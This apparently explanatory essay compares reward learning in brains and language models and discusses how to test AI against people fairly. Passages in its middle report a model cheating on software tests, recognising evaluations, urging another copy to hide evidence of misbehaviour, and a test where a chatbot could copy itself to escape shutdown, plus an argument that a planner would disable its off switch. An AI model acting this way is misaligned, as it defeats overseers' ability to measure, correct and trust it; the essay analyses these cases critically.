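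The best-known evidence about reward came from a surgical mistake. James Olds, a psychologist with little experience of brain surgery, meant to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain but put it much further forward. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) describes how Olds let the rat wander on a table and occasionally switched on the current. The rat kept returning to the spot where this had happened, and when Olds chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. He and Peter Milner then built a box in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains, and published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

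In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a review of the later experiments, Olds (1958) reported that rats pressed a pedal about five times an hour or less once they had found that it did nothing. When pressing it stimulated the back of the hypothalamus through an electrode, they often pressed it 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats would cross a painfully electrified floor to reach the pedal, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate for food.

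The stimulation also trained the rats to run through a maze with the pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had received no stimulation that day before the 12-second run, so they must have remembered the route and what was at the end of it.

A reward signal normally accompanies something useful, such as food or warmth, but an animal will work for the signal alone, as these rats did for the current. *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats will even choose it over food and water. They did not do so at every electrode site. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24 hours.

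### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has built a theory of the whole brain around such signals. Adam Marblestone explains it in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. In this theory, a learning part, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge of the world and builds a model of it from experience. A steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by genes and sends the signals that train the learning part. Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to the learning part. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to talk largely because their steering parts reward different things.

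The steering part of the brain rewards play, exploration and company as well as food and survival. A reward for surviving to old age would come too late to teach an animal anything, so animals evolved rewards that come earlier.

People care about things no gene could specify. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, but the hypothalamus cannot contain an inborn concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link learned concepts to inborn responses by learning to predict what the steering part is about to do. Suppose a toddler tastes cake and the steering part responds to the sugar. An assessor receives input from neurons that are active for the cake, the plate and the colour of the tablecloth. Only the cake reliably predicts the response, so its connection grows stronger and the others weaken. Soon the thought of cake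 alone activates the assessor. Shame would work the same way, with a more complicated thought and an inborn response to social threat.

The broad division has fair support, including from the hunger and thirst experiments and from birdsong. Dopamine neurons in a young songbird fire according to how closely each note matches its tutor's song, so the bird's brain generates a reward by comparing its singing with its memory of that song. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we might expect if detailed evolved instructions were concentrated there. But these regions also control breathing, sleep and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway.

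The Thought Assessors are conjecture. Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and nearby areas, but nobody has mapped them. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which is suggestive but far from enough to explain human shame. Marblestone, who finds the theory convincing, says its details are far from validated and that testing them would take large brain-mapping projects.

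### What training rewards in a language model

Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction. Predicting the next word of a prayer can reduce a model's error as much as predicting the next word of a ransom note, so this stage favours no particular purpose. The resulting network can continue the writing of people with many different purposes.

Reinforcement learning is more selective. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. In a common method, the weights change for each answer according to:

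Δw = η × (R − R̄) × ∂ ln p / ∂w

R is the answer's reward, R̄ is the average reward for all eight answers, and p is the probability that the model would write that answer. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25. R − R̄ is then +0.75 for each correct answer, which becomes more likely, and −0.25 for each wrong answer, which becomes less likely. This difference resembles the reward prediction error that dopamine neurons seem to carry, since both compare a reward with an average or expected reward.

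No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, so developers also train models on approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to give each answer a score r such that:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one, the flattering answer scores about 0.4 higher. A model trained only to raise this score would end up flattering nearly everyone, including the 40% who preferred bluntness. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

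In both the brain and the model, a signal strengthens whatever led to a good outcome. But a brain produces many of these signals itself, throughout its life, while a model's signals come from software and people outside it and usually stop when its weights become fixed. A mouse that has just eaten also has less reason to eat again, whereas a model's thousandth correct answer can receive as much reward as its first.

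### Karpathy's argument from optimisation pressure

Andrej Karpathy said in an October 2025 interview that AI companies are building "ghosts" instead of animals, because they train models to imitate people and do not rerun evolution (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). The next month, in *The space of minds*, he argued more generally that the most important difference between brains and models is what each was optimised for, though they also run on different materials and probably learn by different rules.

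Evolution shaped animals to stay alive, reproduce, compete for status and deal with one another. Three other pressures shape language models. Pretraining makes them imitate text of any kind. Reinforcement learning makes them good at guessing what a task rewards. Companies also compare versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the version that brings more people back, which favours models that please users. Karpathy calls this commercial evolution. His descriptions of a model that "craves" approval, and similar phrases, are best read as figurative accounts of how it behaves.

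He explains the jagged abilities of models the same way. Animals face so many dangers that failing at any task can kill them, so they are under pressure to be competent at everything. There is no comparable penalty when a model miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", so the weakness can persist.

The example is poor because there is another possible explanation for the miscounting. A model receives a word as one or a few tokens rather than as separate letters, much as a person who hears a word does not see its spelling. If this is the cause, the model should count much better when it is given the letters one by one, even with no extra training.

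The contrast with animals is also overstated, because selection leaves animals bad at things that rarely matter to them. Fish in dark caves have lost their eyes over many generations, and people, whose ancestors never had to multiply five-digit numbers, are slow and unreliable at it. These cases support Karpathy's mechanism, since abilities decline or never develop without pressure for them. But they also suggest that people look evenly skilled partly because we test them on things people need.

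The gap described earlier between models' results in mathematics and in open-ended research also fits this mechanism, since a program can easily reward correct answers in mathematics but not in open-ended research. However, pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Companies would profit from a model that learned from months of work as an employee does, yet GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Household robots lag partly because there is too little data to train them. Karpathy's essay does not include an experiment to test the mechanism. A good test would be to train copies of one pretrained model on different sets of tasks, with equal computing, and see whether each copy's strengths and weaknesses matched the predictions.

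Different pressures can also produce similar abilities. GPT-2 often made the same wrong guess as people about the next word of a story, although nothing in its training resembled a struggle to survive. It had learned from text that people wrote, and Karpathy accepts that this complicates his account. His argument seems stronger for motives than for abilities. A model can learn to describe hunger from text, but when its data centre is short of power, no part of the model becomes more active and makes electricity more rewarding.

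### Why neither wants what shaped it

Evolution selected for leaving surviving descendants, but most people do not try to have as many as possible. Evolution instead gave them a desire for sex and an attachment to children, which used to lead to descendants reliably enough. Many people now use contraception to satisfy the desire for sex without conceiving. Similarly, *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* suggests that the mechanisms that once drove animals to rich food in times of shortage may now contribute to obesity.

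Similarly, the scorer that developers use to reward a model may not match the task they have in mind. Suppose a model must write a program, and the scorer gives 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while a trick that exploits a flaw in the tests always passes, so training will favour the trick. If inspectors catch the trick half the time and score it 0, it still averages 0.5, against 0.4 for an honest attempt. They would have to catch it more than 60% of the time for honest attempts to score higher on average.

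METR (2026) found behaviour of this kind when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

This is good evidence that the model learned to satisfy scorers in ways its developers did not intend. It does not prove that the model has a lasting desire for high scores, like the desire a rat seems to have for the electric current. The reward in the formula changes the weights from outside, and the model may never represent it. The model may instead have learned something closer to a habit that certain kinds of task bring out. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, which would be odd if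 a fixed desire were the only cause.

### The dispute over self-preservation

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that people are wrong to expect an intelligent machine to fight for its survival. Intelligence helps a system reach a goal but does not supply the goal. Living things want to survive because natural selection eliminated those that did not try, and AI systems have no such history. They think we connect intelligence with dominance because we are primates. If we had evolved from orangutans, which mostly live alone, the connection might not seem obvious.

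Their critics reply that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a delivery robot has a 90% chance of completing its round if nobody interferes, and a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If disabling the switch took a little time but still left an 85% chance of success, a planner designed only to maximize that chance would disable it. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell is scornful of the idea that we can just switch such machines off, because it assumes they would be too stupid to anticipate the attempt.

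The critics have the stronger logical argument. LeCun and Zador show that machines lack an inherited drive, but their argument does not rule out self-preservation as a means to another goal. In the robot example, however, the critics' reply assumes that the robot foresees the shutdown, can prevent it and cares only about the delivery. If its designers made any interference with the switch count as a loss of 1, disabling it would be worth 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

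The evidence from real models is harder to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton has said of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines one of the tests behind such claims. Researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email announcing that it would be shut down because the company had abandoned that goal. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton about a survival instinct, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals would adopt survival as one.

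The test gave the chatbot an overriding goal, a threat to its survival and a means of escape, so at most it supports Hinton's point about subgoals and is not evidence of an instinct. A simpler possibility is that the chatbot continued the story as many human writers would. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the goal and keeping the threat. If the chatbot resisted only to achieve its goal, it should then stop resisting, but if it was imitating stories about machines, it might resist anyway.

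Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. METR reports that OpenAI told it of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence, like staying switched on, helps with many goals. METR did not report that the model systematically sought power, and it thought OpenAI would probably have noticed if the model had, because the misbehaviour was open.

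### Effort, incentives and awareness of a test

A test score reflects ability only if the person or model tries to do the task as the tester intends. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues pooled experiments that offered some people rewards for doing well on intelligence tests. The rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac ran new experiments with healthy adults and found a gain of around 2.5 points. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for adult volunteers, who have already chosen to take part. Neither figure measures how hard people try at a dull task that lasts for hours.

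A model does not get bored, but the tester can control a kind of effort by choosing how much it reasons before answering. A fair report of human and model scores should therefore state how much the human participants were paid and which reasoning setting the model used.

Cheating can distort a score much more than low effort does. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
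|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Researchers would have the same problem with a student who copied half the answers in an exam.

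The model also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and reasoned about how the test worked. This matters most for tests of conduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it takes to be ordinary, but in only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 12.5%. As models get better at spotting tests, the measured rate will fall towards 5% even if they behave no better in ordinary tasks. METR therefore worries about future models that appear to behave better, and says outside testers could not tell whether the improvement was real without deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

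### Whether intelligence needs goals of its own

Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks accept that today's models do not form independent goals or act without a prompt, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start them. In a passage quoted in a comment on Daily Nous, they reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a model to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. They think we conflate intelligence and autonomy because people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

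Will Conner, who posted the passage, thinks this conclusion is hasty. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, the oracle might be intelligent but not generally intelligent, and the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

Much depends on which goals Conner means. People show plenty of intelligence when pursuing goals that others set for them, as in an exam, and Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not depend on where an agent's goals come from. Long tasks also require smaller goals along the way, and AI agents already set those themselves. For example, a coding agent may decide to reproduce a bug before fixing it without being told to. GPT-5.6 Sol even pursued aims that its testers had ruled out, though few people would consider that a sign of general intelligence.

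Conner's objection is stronger when applied to choosing what to work on. Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by cognitive tasks that plausibly include deciding which problem deserves attention. A bookkeeper who has finished the month's claims may wonder why one department spends so much on taxis and use the afternoon to find out. A model that waits for a prompt won't begin such an investigation on its own, but a firm could easily add a timer that starts the model each morning with an instruction to look for problems. The harder test is whether the model would then choose a problem worth investigating, such as the taxi spending, over a trivial one, such as the price of staples.

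## Whether the differences undermine comparison: arguments and studies of fair testing

A firm can find out whether a model chooses sensible problems to work on only by watching what it does, as it would with a new bookkeeper. But the model and the bookkeeper differ in how they learn, what they are made of and where their goals come from. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether, given these differences, the same behaviour is evidence of the same ability.

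### The case for judging by behaviour

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, reports that judges in a 2025 test at the university took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge had to choose between one machine and one person, so they recognised the real person only 27% of the time. Being mistaken for a machine surely didn't make the people less intelligent, so the test must partly measure how well a player fits the judge's idea of a person. GPT-4.5 also did far worse when the researchers didn't tell it to play a particular character.

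Rapaport (2026) defends Turing by arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we consider a model intelligent. That may well describe how people will come to use the word, but it doesn't help a firm decide what work to give the model.

Philosophers have another reason for looking at behaviour, which they call multiple realisability. An abacus and an electronic calculator can both add, though one uses beads and the other circuits. Hilary Putnam and others argued in the 1960s that creatures made of very different materials could likewise share mental states. If so, the lack of neurons doesn't rule out intelligence, though it doesn't follow that every system with the right output is intelligent.

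Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that we should judge models the way we judge one another. We judge whether a colleague understands tax law by what she says and how she solves problems, not by looking inside her head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates.

Johnson explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle includes gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the top is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They think current models already meet the lower two. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and they see the human brain as only one possible design for intelligence.

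This is a fair answer to anyone who demands more of a model than of a person. But when we judge a colleague by her answers, we also know that she has a human brain, went to school and isn't looking the answers up.

### Block's look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass Turing's test by storing every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. Its programmers wrote every line in advance, so any intelligence in the replies is theirs. The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses this argument against Chen and colleagues in a comment on Daily Nous.

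Nobody could build such a machine. Even if only 20 words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible 100-word conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example is about what "intelligent" means. He is right that good output can't be the definition of intelligence. But he also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

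Language models are not tables of this kind. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up about 6 × 10¹² bits, far too few to store every conversation it could have. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, objects that calling models "just" look-up tables suggests rote memorisation, when there is evidence that they can learn general methods. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that models trained only to predict the next token can solve problems they could not have memorised, but fail at some that people find trivial.

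A related complaint is that models only interpolate, meaning they fill in gaps between examples they have already seen. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) doubts that this idea is still useful. When inputs can vary in thousands of ways at once, almost every new input lies outside the range of the earlier examples, so nearly all of a network's responses to new inputs count as extrapolation.

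A model can still memorise particular questions, so a good score might come partly from stored answers, even though the model as a whole is nothing like Block's machine.

### How a system's history changes the evidence

Maudlin's other argument, about evidence, is harder to answer. He argues that it is not a bias to consider how a system came about before deciding what its behaviour proves. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

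The rule for updating beliefs in probability theory makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a right answer with the ability ÷ chance of a right answer without it)

Suppose anyone with the ability a question tests answers it correctly 90% of the time. A student who lacks the ability and has no notes might answer correctly 5% of the time, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that she has the ability by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18. A model that lacks the ability might still answer correctly 60% of the time because the question was in its training text, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that it has the ability by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

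Chen and colleagues can reply that weak evidence adds up. If each correct answer multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1.5, ten would multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, but only if the answers are independent evidence. If the model has read the whole exam, that alone could explain all ten. Freshly written questions avoid this problem because they reduce the model's chance of answering correctly without the ability. Maudlin's argument is therefore a good reason to test a model differently from a student, but it doesn't show what the result will be.

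Some scientists recommend a stricter rule, which Rushing (2024) states in terms of probability in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. If a system lacks that feature, its right answers don't change the odds that it has the ability. That seems too strict, since a model that solves new problems is surely more likely to have the relevant ability than one that fails at them.

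### Whether only people are black boxes

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes judged by their output. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built the models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what models do, so there is no need to infer understanding. On this view, showing that a system has general intelligence would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

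However, knowing how developers trained a network is different from knowing how it solves a problem. Gradient descent can produce a network that has memorised a list of sums or one that can add, so knowing the training rule isn't enough to tell which it produced. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says of these models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, also argue that critics who call models "just next-token predictors" need to justify the conclusion they draw from that description.

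People would also fail Vannacci's standard if science advanced far enough. If neuroscientists could explain everything a woman says in terms of her neurons, her behaviour would no longer go beyond its known mechanism. She would still be as intelligent as before, just as a calculator can still multiply after its circuits have been fully explained.

### Individuals, groups and copies

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject the comparison on the grounds that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. They argue that scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and a language that took thousands of years to develop, and that groups can outperform their best members. They therefore consider it a category error to compare a model with one isolated person.

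People achieve little alone, and a test that bars colleagues and reference books may underestimate what a professional can do. But a model also depends on other people's work, because it learned from text that millions of them wrote. Comparing individuals can still make sense. A patient who needs a scan read wants to know whether this doctor or this model will read it correctly, even though both rely on centuries of medicine. The comparison becomes unfair when it sets one side's collective achievements against the other's individual ones, such as all of human science against a single chat.

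It is also less obvious what counts as an individual model. Another commenter on Leiter Reports sees no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with GPT-5. Testers can deal with this by stating which weights, harness and stored memory they used.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to infer abilities from imperfect behaviour. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind a capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Performance can be a misleading sign of competence, as when a student does well by cheating or badly because of panic. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the definition of competence for models, making it the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This avoids assuming that a model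 knows things as a person does.

Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in his 2020 paper *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. One of his examples concerns images that look like television static to people but that networks confidently label as, say, a robin. The network has to choose from a list of labels, while a person is free to call the image static, and this made the difference between how networks and people see look larger than it was. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine would pick, people chose the network's label more often than expected by chance.

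According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who test models usually ask whether a good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom whether a bad score hides competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second possibility. A model without instruction tuning may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, yet it may assign the highest probability to the right continuation of the story.

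### Idealised people and unfamiliar methods

The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies this idea to grammar tests, where researchers might demand near-perfect scores from a network but dismiss people's errors as slips. On BLiMP, the set of sentence pairs described earlier, individual people chose correctly close to 90% of the time. A network that scored 90% would match them, but a researcher who assumed adults never make mistakes might say it had failed.

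Researchers can also dismiss a model's success because its method is unfamiliar, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf think a method should count as competence if it is general and flexible, whether or not people use it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found such a method in a small network that they trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network first memorised the examples, then learned to represent numbers as angles and add the angles, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward by 8 hours and then by 7 takes it from 12 to 3. Few people would calculate a remainder this way, but the method worked on sums the network had not seen.

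The method still matters for predicting what else a system can do. A person who can find remainders after dividing by 113 can also do it for 127, while this network would need more training. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the network's ability because its method is strange, or to assume that it has every ability a person with the same score would have.

Some failures come from obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as too little processing. Millière and Rathkopf call these obstacles auxiliary factors. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds. Its weights had not changed, so the early mistake didn't mean that it lacked the ability to find the answer.

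Careless researchers can use this idea to excuse any failure. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on new analogy puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the solver works out what "i j k l" becomes if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. The models did much worse, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

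Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. If so, a model that gets help with counting should recover, and the team reported that GPT-4 did when it could write and run code. That supports their explanation, but people had solved the puzzles without code. They could look back at the printed alphabet, which may have served a similar purpose. The dispute about analogy depends partly on whether people and models had equal help, which is debatable.

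### Matching instructions and practice

Tests of grammar are a clearer case in which conditions changed the result. In the sentence "the dogs that the boy near the fences watches are asleep", "watches" must agree with "boy" and "are" with "dogs", although other nouns come between them. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. But the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no explanation of the task.

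Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the model's input. The models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of nesting than the people had seen. When Lampinen re-examined the human data, he found that people may have been guessing on the hardest sentences at first. The original comparison had therefore tested people who had practiced against models that had not. Adding a few examples reversed its conclusion, although they are not the same as a training session.

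Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether extra task demands hurt the performance of weaker models more than that of stronger ones. Psychologists see this pattern in children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question. Hu and Frank used 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. In one test, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In another version, they asked the model which sentence was more correct.

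Both versions require the same choice, but answering the question in words also requires understanding the request. Models generally did better when the researchers compared probabilities directly, and the advantage was smaller for larger models. The researchers found the same pattern when models had to predict the last word of a passage. When they tested one model at ten stages of its training, less demanding tests also revealed its abilities earlier. In the Pythia family of models, however, the advantage hardly changed with size.

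Hu and Frank also compared choosing an answer with producing one. Models usually did better when they only had to choose. For analogies, this advantage also shrank as models grew, but the change was not statistically significant for problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one such problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

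This comparison is less convincing than the one for grammar, because a model can gain from guessing when it is given options. Hu and Frank measured the difference in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets 10% right when it must produce the answers and 55% when it chooses between two options, a difference of 2.4 in log odds. A model that knows 90% gets 90% and 95%, a difference of about 0.75. Guessing alone could therefore make the advantage of having options shrink as models improve. It can't explain the grammar result in the same way, because both versions of that test offered two sentences.

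Developers now train most models to follow instructions, so a current assistant would probably understand the question about Rachelle. Other formats can still cause trouble. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the official harness deleted a model's reasoning after every move.

### What a human baseline has to match

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can have high validity for people but low validity for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score may therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

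Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 32.4% of the articles included a human baseline, and 38.2% of the benchmarks reused questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which increases the risk that a model was trained on them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. On a 100-question test, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a model that scores 84% and a person who scores 80% may be equally good.

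Even when a human baseline exists, it can mislead. In another 2025 review, Kevin Wei and colleagues examined 115 human baselines and found many shortcomings in how researchers had collected and reported them. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, takes most of its human results from published studies instead of testing people on its own versions. Its pictures for a memory test are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so agents look better compared with people than they should.

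The remedy is to give people and models the same experiment. *CogGym* (2026) converts each experiment into a common format that a program can show to people as a web page or pass to a model. It also collects new human answers and drops experiments whose original results don't replicate.

Researchers still have to decide which people to test. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the model. This sample suits comparisons of general ability, but a hospital buying software to read scans would want to compare the software with radiologists. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's.

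Giving people and models matching tools can change what a comparison measures. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people had about four hours to build an AI agent for each task and could use the assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The artificial agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. The comparison is realistic for an employer whose staff use such tools, but it sets a model against people working with another model, so we can't attribute the difference to human ability alone.

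### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam that American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which consists of multiple-choice questions, essays and longer practical tasks.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez examined GPT-4's reported top-10% ranking. The ranking appeared to rest on a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July and tended to score lower. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups.

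| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | – |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The score best supports the claim that GPT-4's exam answers were good enough to pass, if the questions were new to it and the graders marked its essays as they would mark a candidate's. Martínez had doubts about the grading because it did not follow the official procedure. Accepting that the answers earned a given mark does not require assuming that GPT-4 thinks like a law graduate. Its rank depends on who it is compared with, and against people who became lawyers it was about average overall and weak on essays.

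The score is much weaker evidence of the ability to do legal work. A bar exam can help select lawyers because candidates have usually spent three years at law school and can already do many things the exam leaves out, such as interviewing a client or remembering what the client said last month. These facts make it reasonable to infer something about a person's legal work from their exam score, but they may not hold for a model.

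On his blog, the philosopher of law Brian Leiter identifies another gap. Models learn from written judgments, but judges sometimes decide partly for reasons they don't write down, such as their views on social policy. He says this is why models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran found this pattern in a 2025 experiment. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant. Law students had responded similarly, but the sympathetic portrayal had influenced the judges.

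A model that learns from published judgments lacks information about judges' unwritten reasons, which is a good reason not to treat its exam score as a measure of how well it predicts judges. A bright student who had read only published judgments would have the same gap in her knowledge, so the gap is a poor reason to call the model unintelligent. One commenter suggests that developers could train models in simulated legal disputes to go beyond written opinions. That might help, but the simulation would need a source of information about the unwritten reasons.

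A model's exam score is also weak evidence about abilities the exam doesn't test. Because of g, a person who does well on a hard exam will probably do fairly well on an unfamiliar puzzle too, but researchers have to measure that relationship separately for models. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but scored zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues.

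The score also doesn't measure how well GPT-4 learns. An employer can reasonably expect a graduate with a high score to pick up a new area of law quickly, because she learned other areas within a few years from a limited number of books and lectures. GPT-4's score doesn't support the same expectation, because it learned from far more text, and OpenAI did not disclose how much of that text concerned law.

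### What each kind of claim needs

A claim that a model does one task better than people requires the fewest assumptions. The questions must be new to both the model and the people, the instructions, time and tools must be comparable, and the report must state who took part and how uncertain the scores are. Block's machine doesn't undermine such a claim, because the claim is only about how well the system answers, however it produces the answers. Vannacci's objection doesn't undermine it either.

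To predict performance on other tasks, researchers also need evidence that test scores go with success on those tasks among models, not just among people. Some human patterns may carry over. In *AppSci-Bench*, people and the agent tended to score well on the same tasks, with a correlation of about 0.81. But only two people took part, and both used an AI assistant, so we can't infer from this how well human difficulty predicts difficulty for models in general. Knowledge of how a system works is most useful for these predictions, because it can suggest where the human pattern won't hold.

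A claim about learning efficiency also has to account for built-in knowledge and practice, as Chollet's definition requires. Final scores can't provide this information, however carefully the tester matches the conditions.

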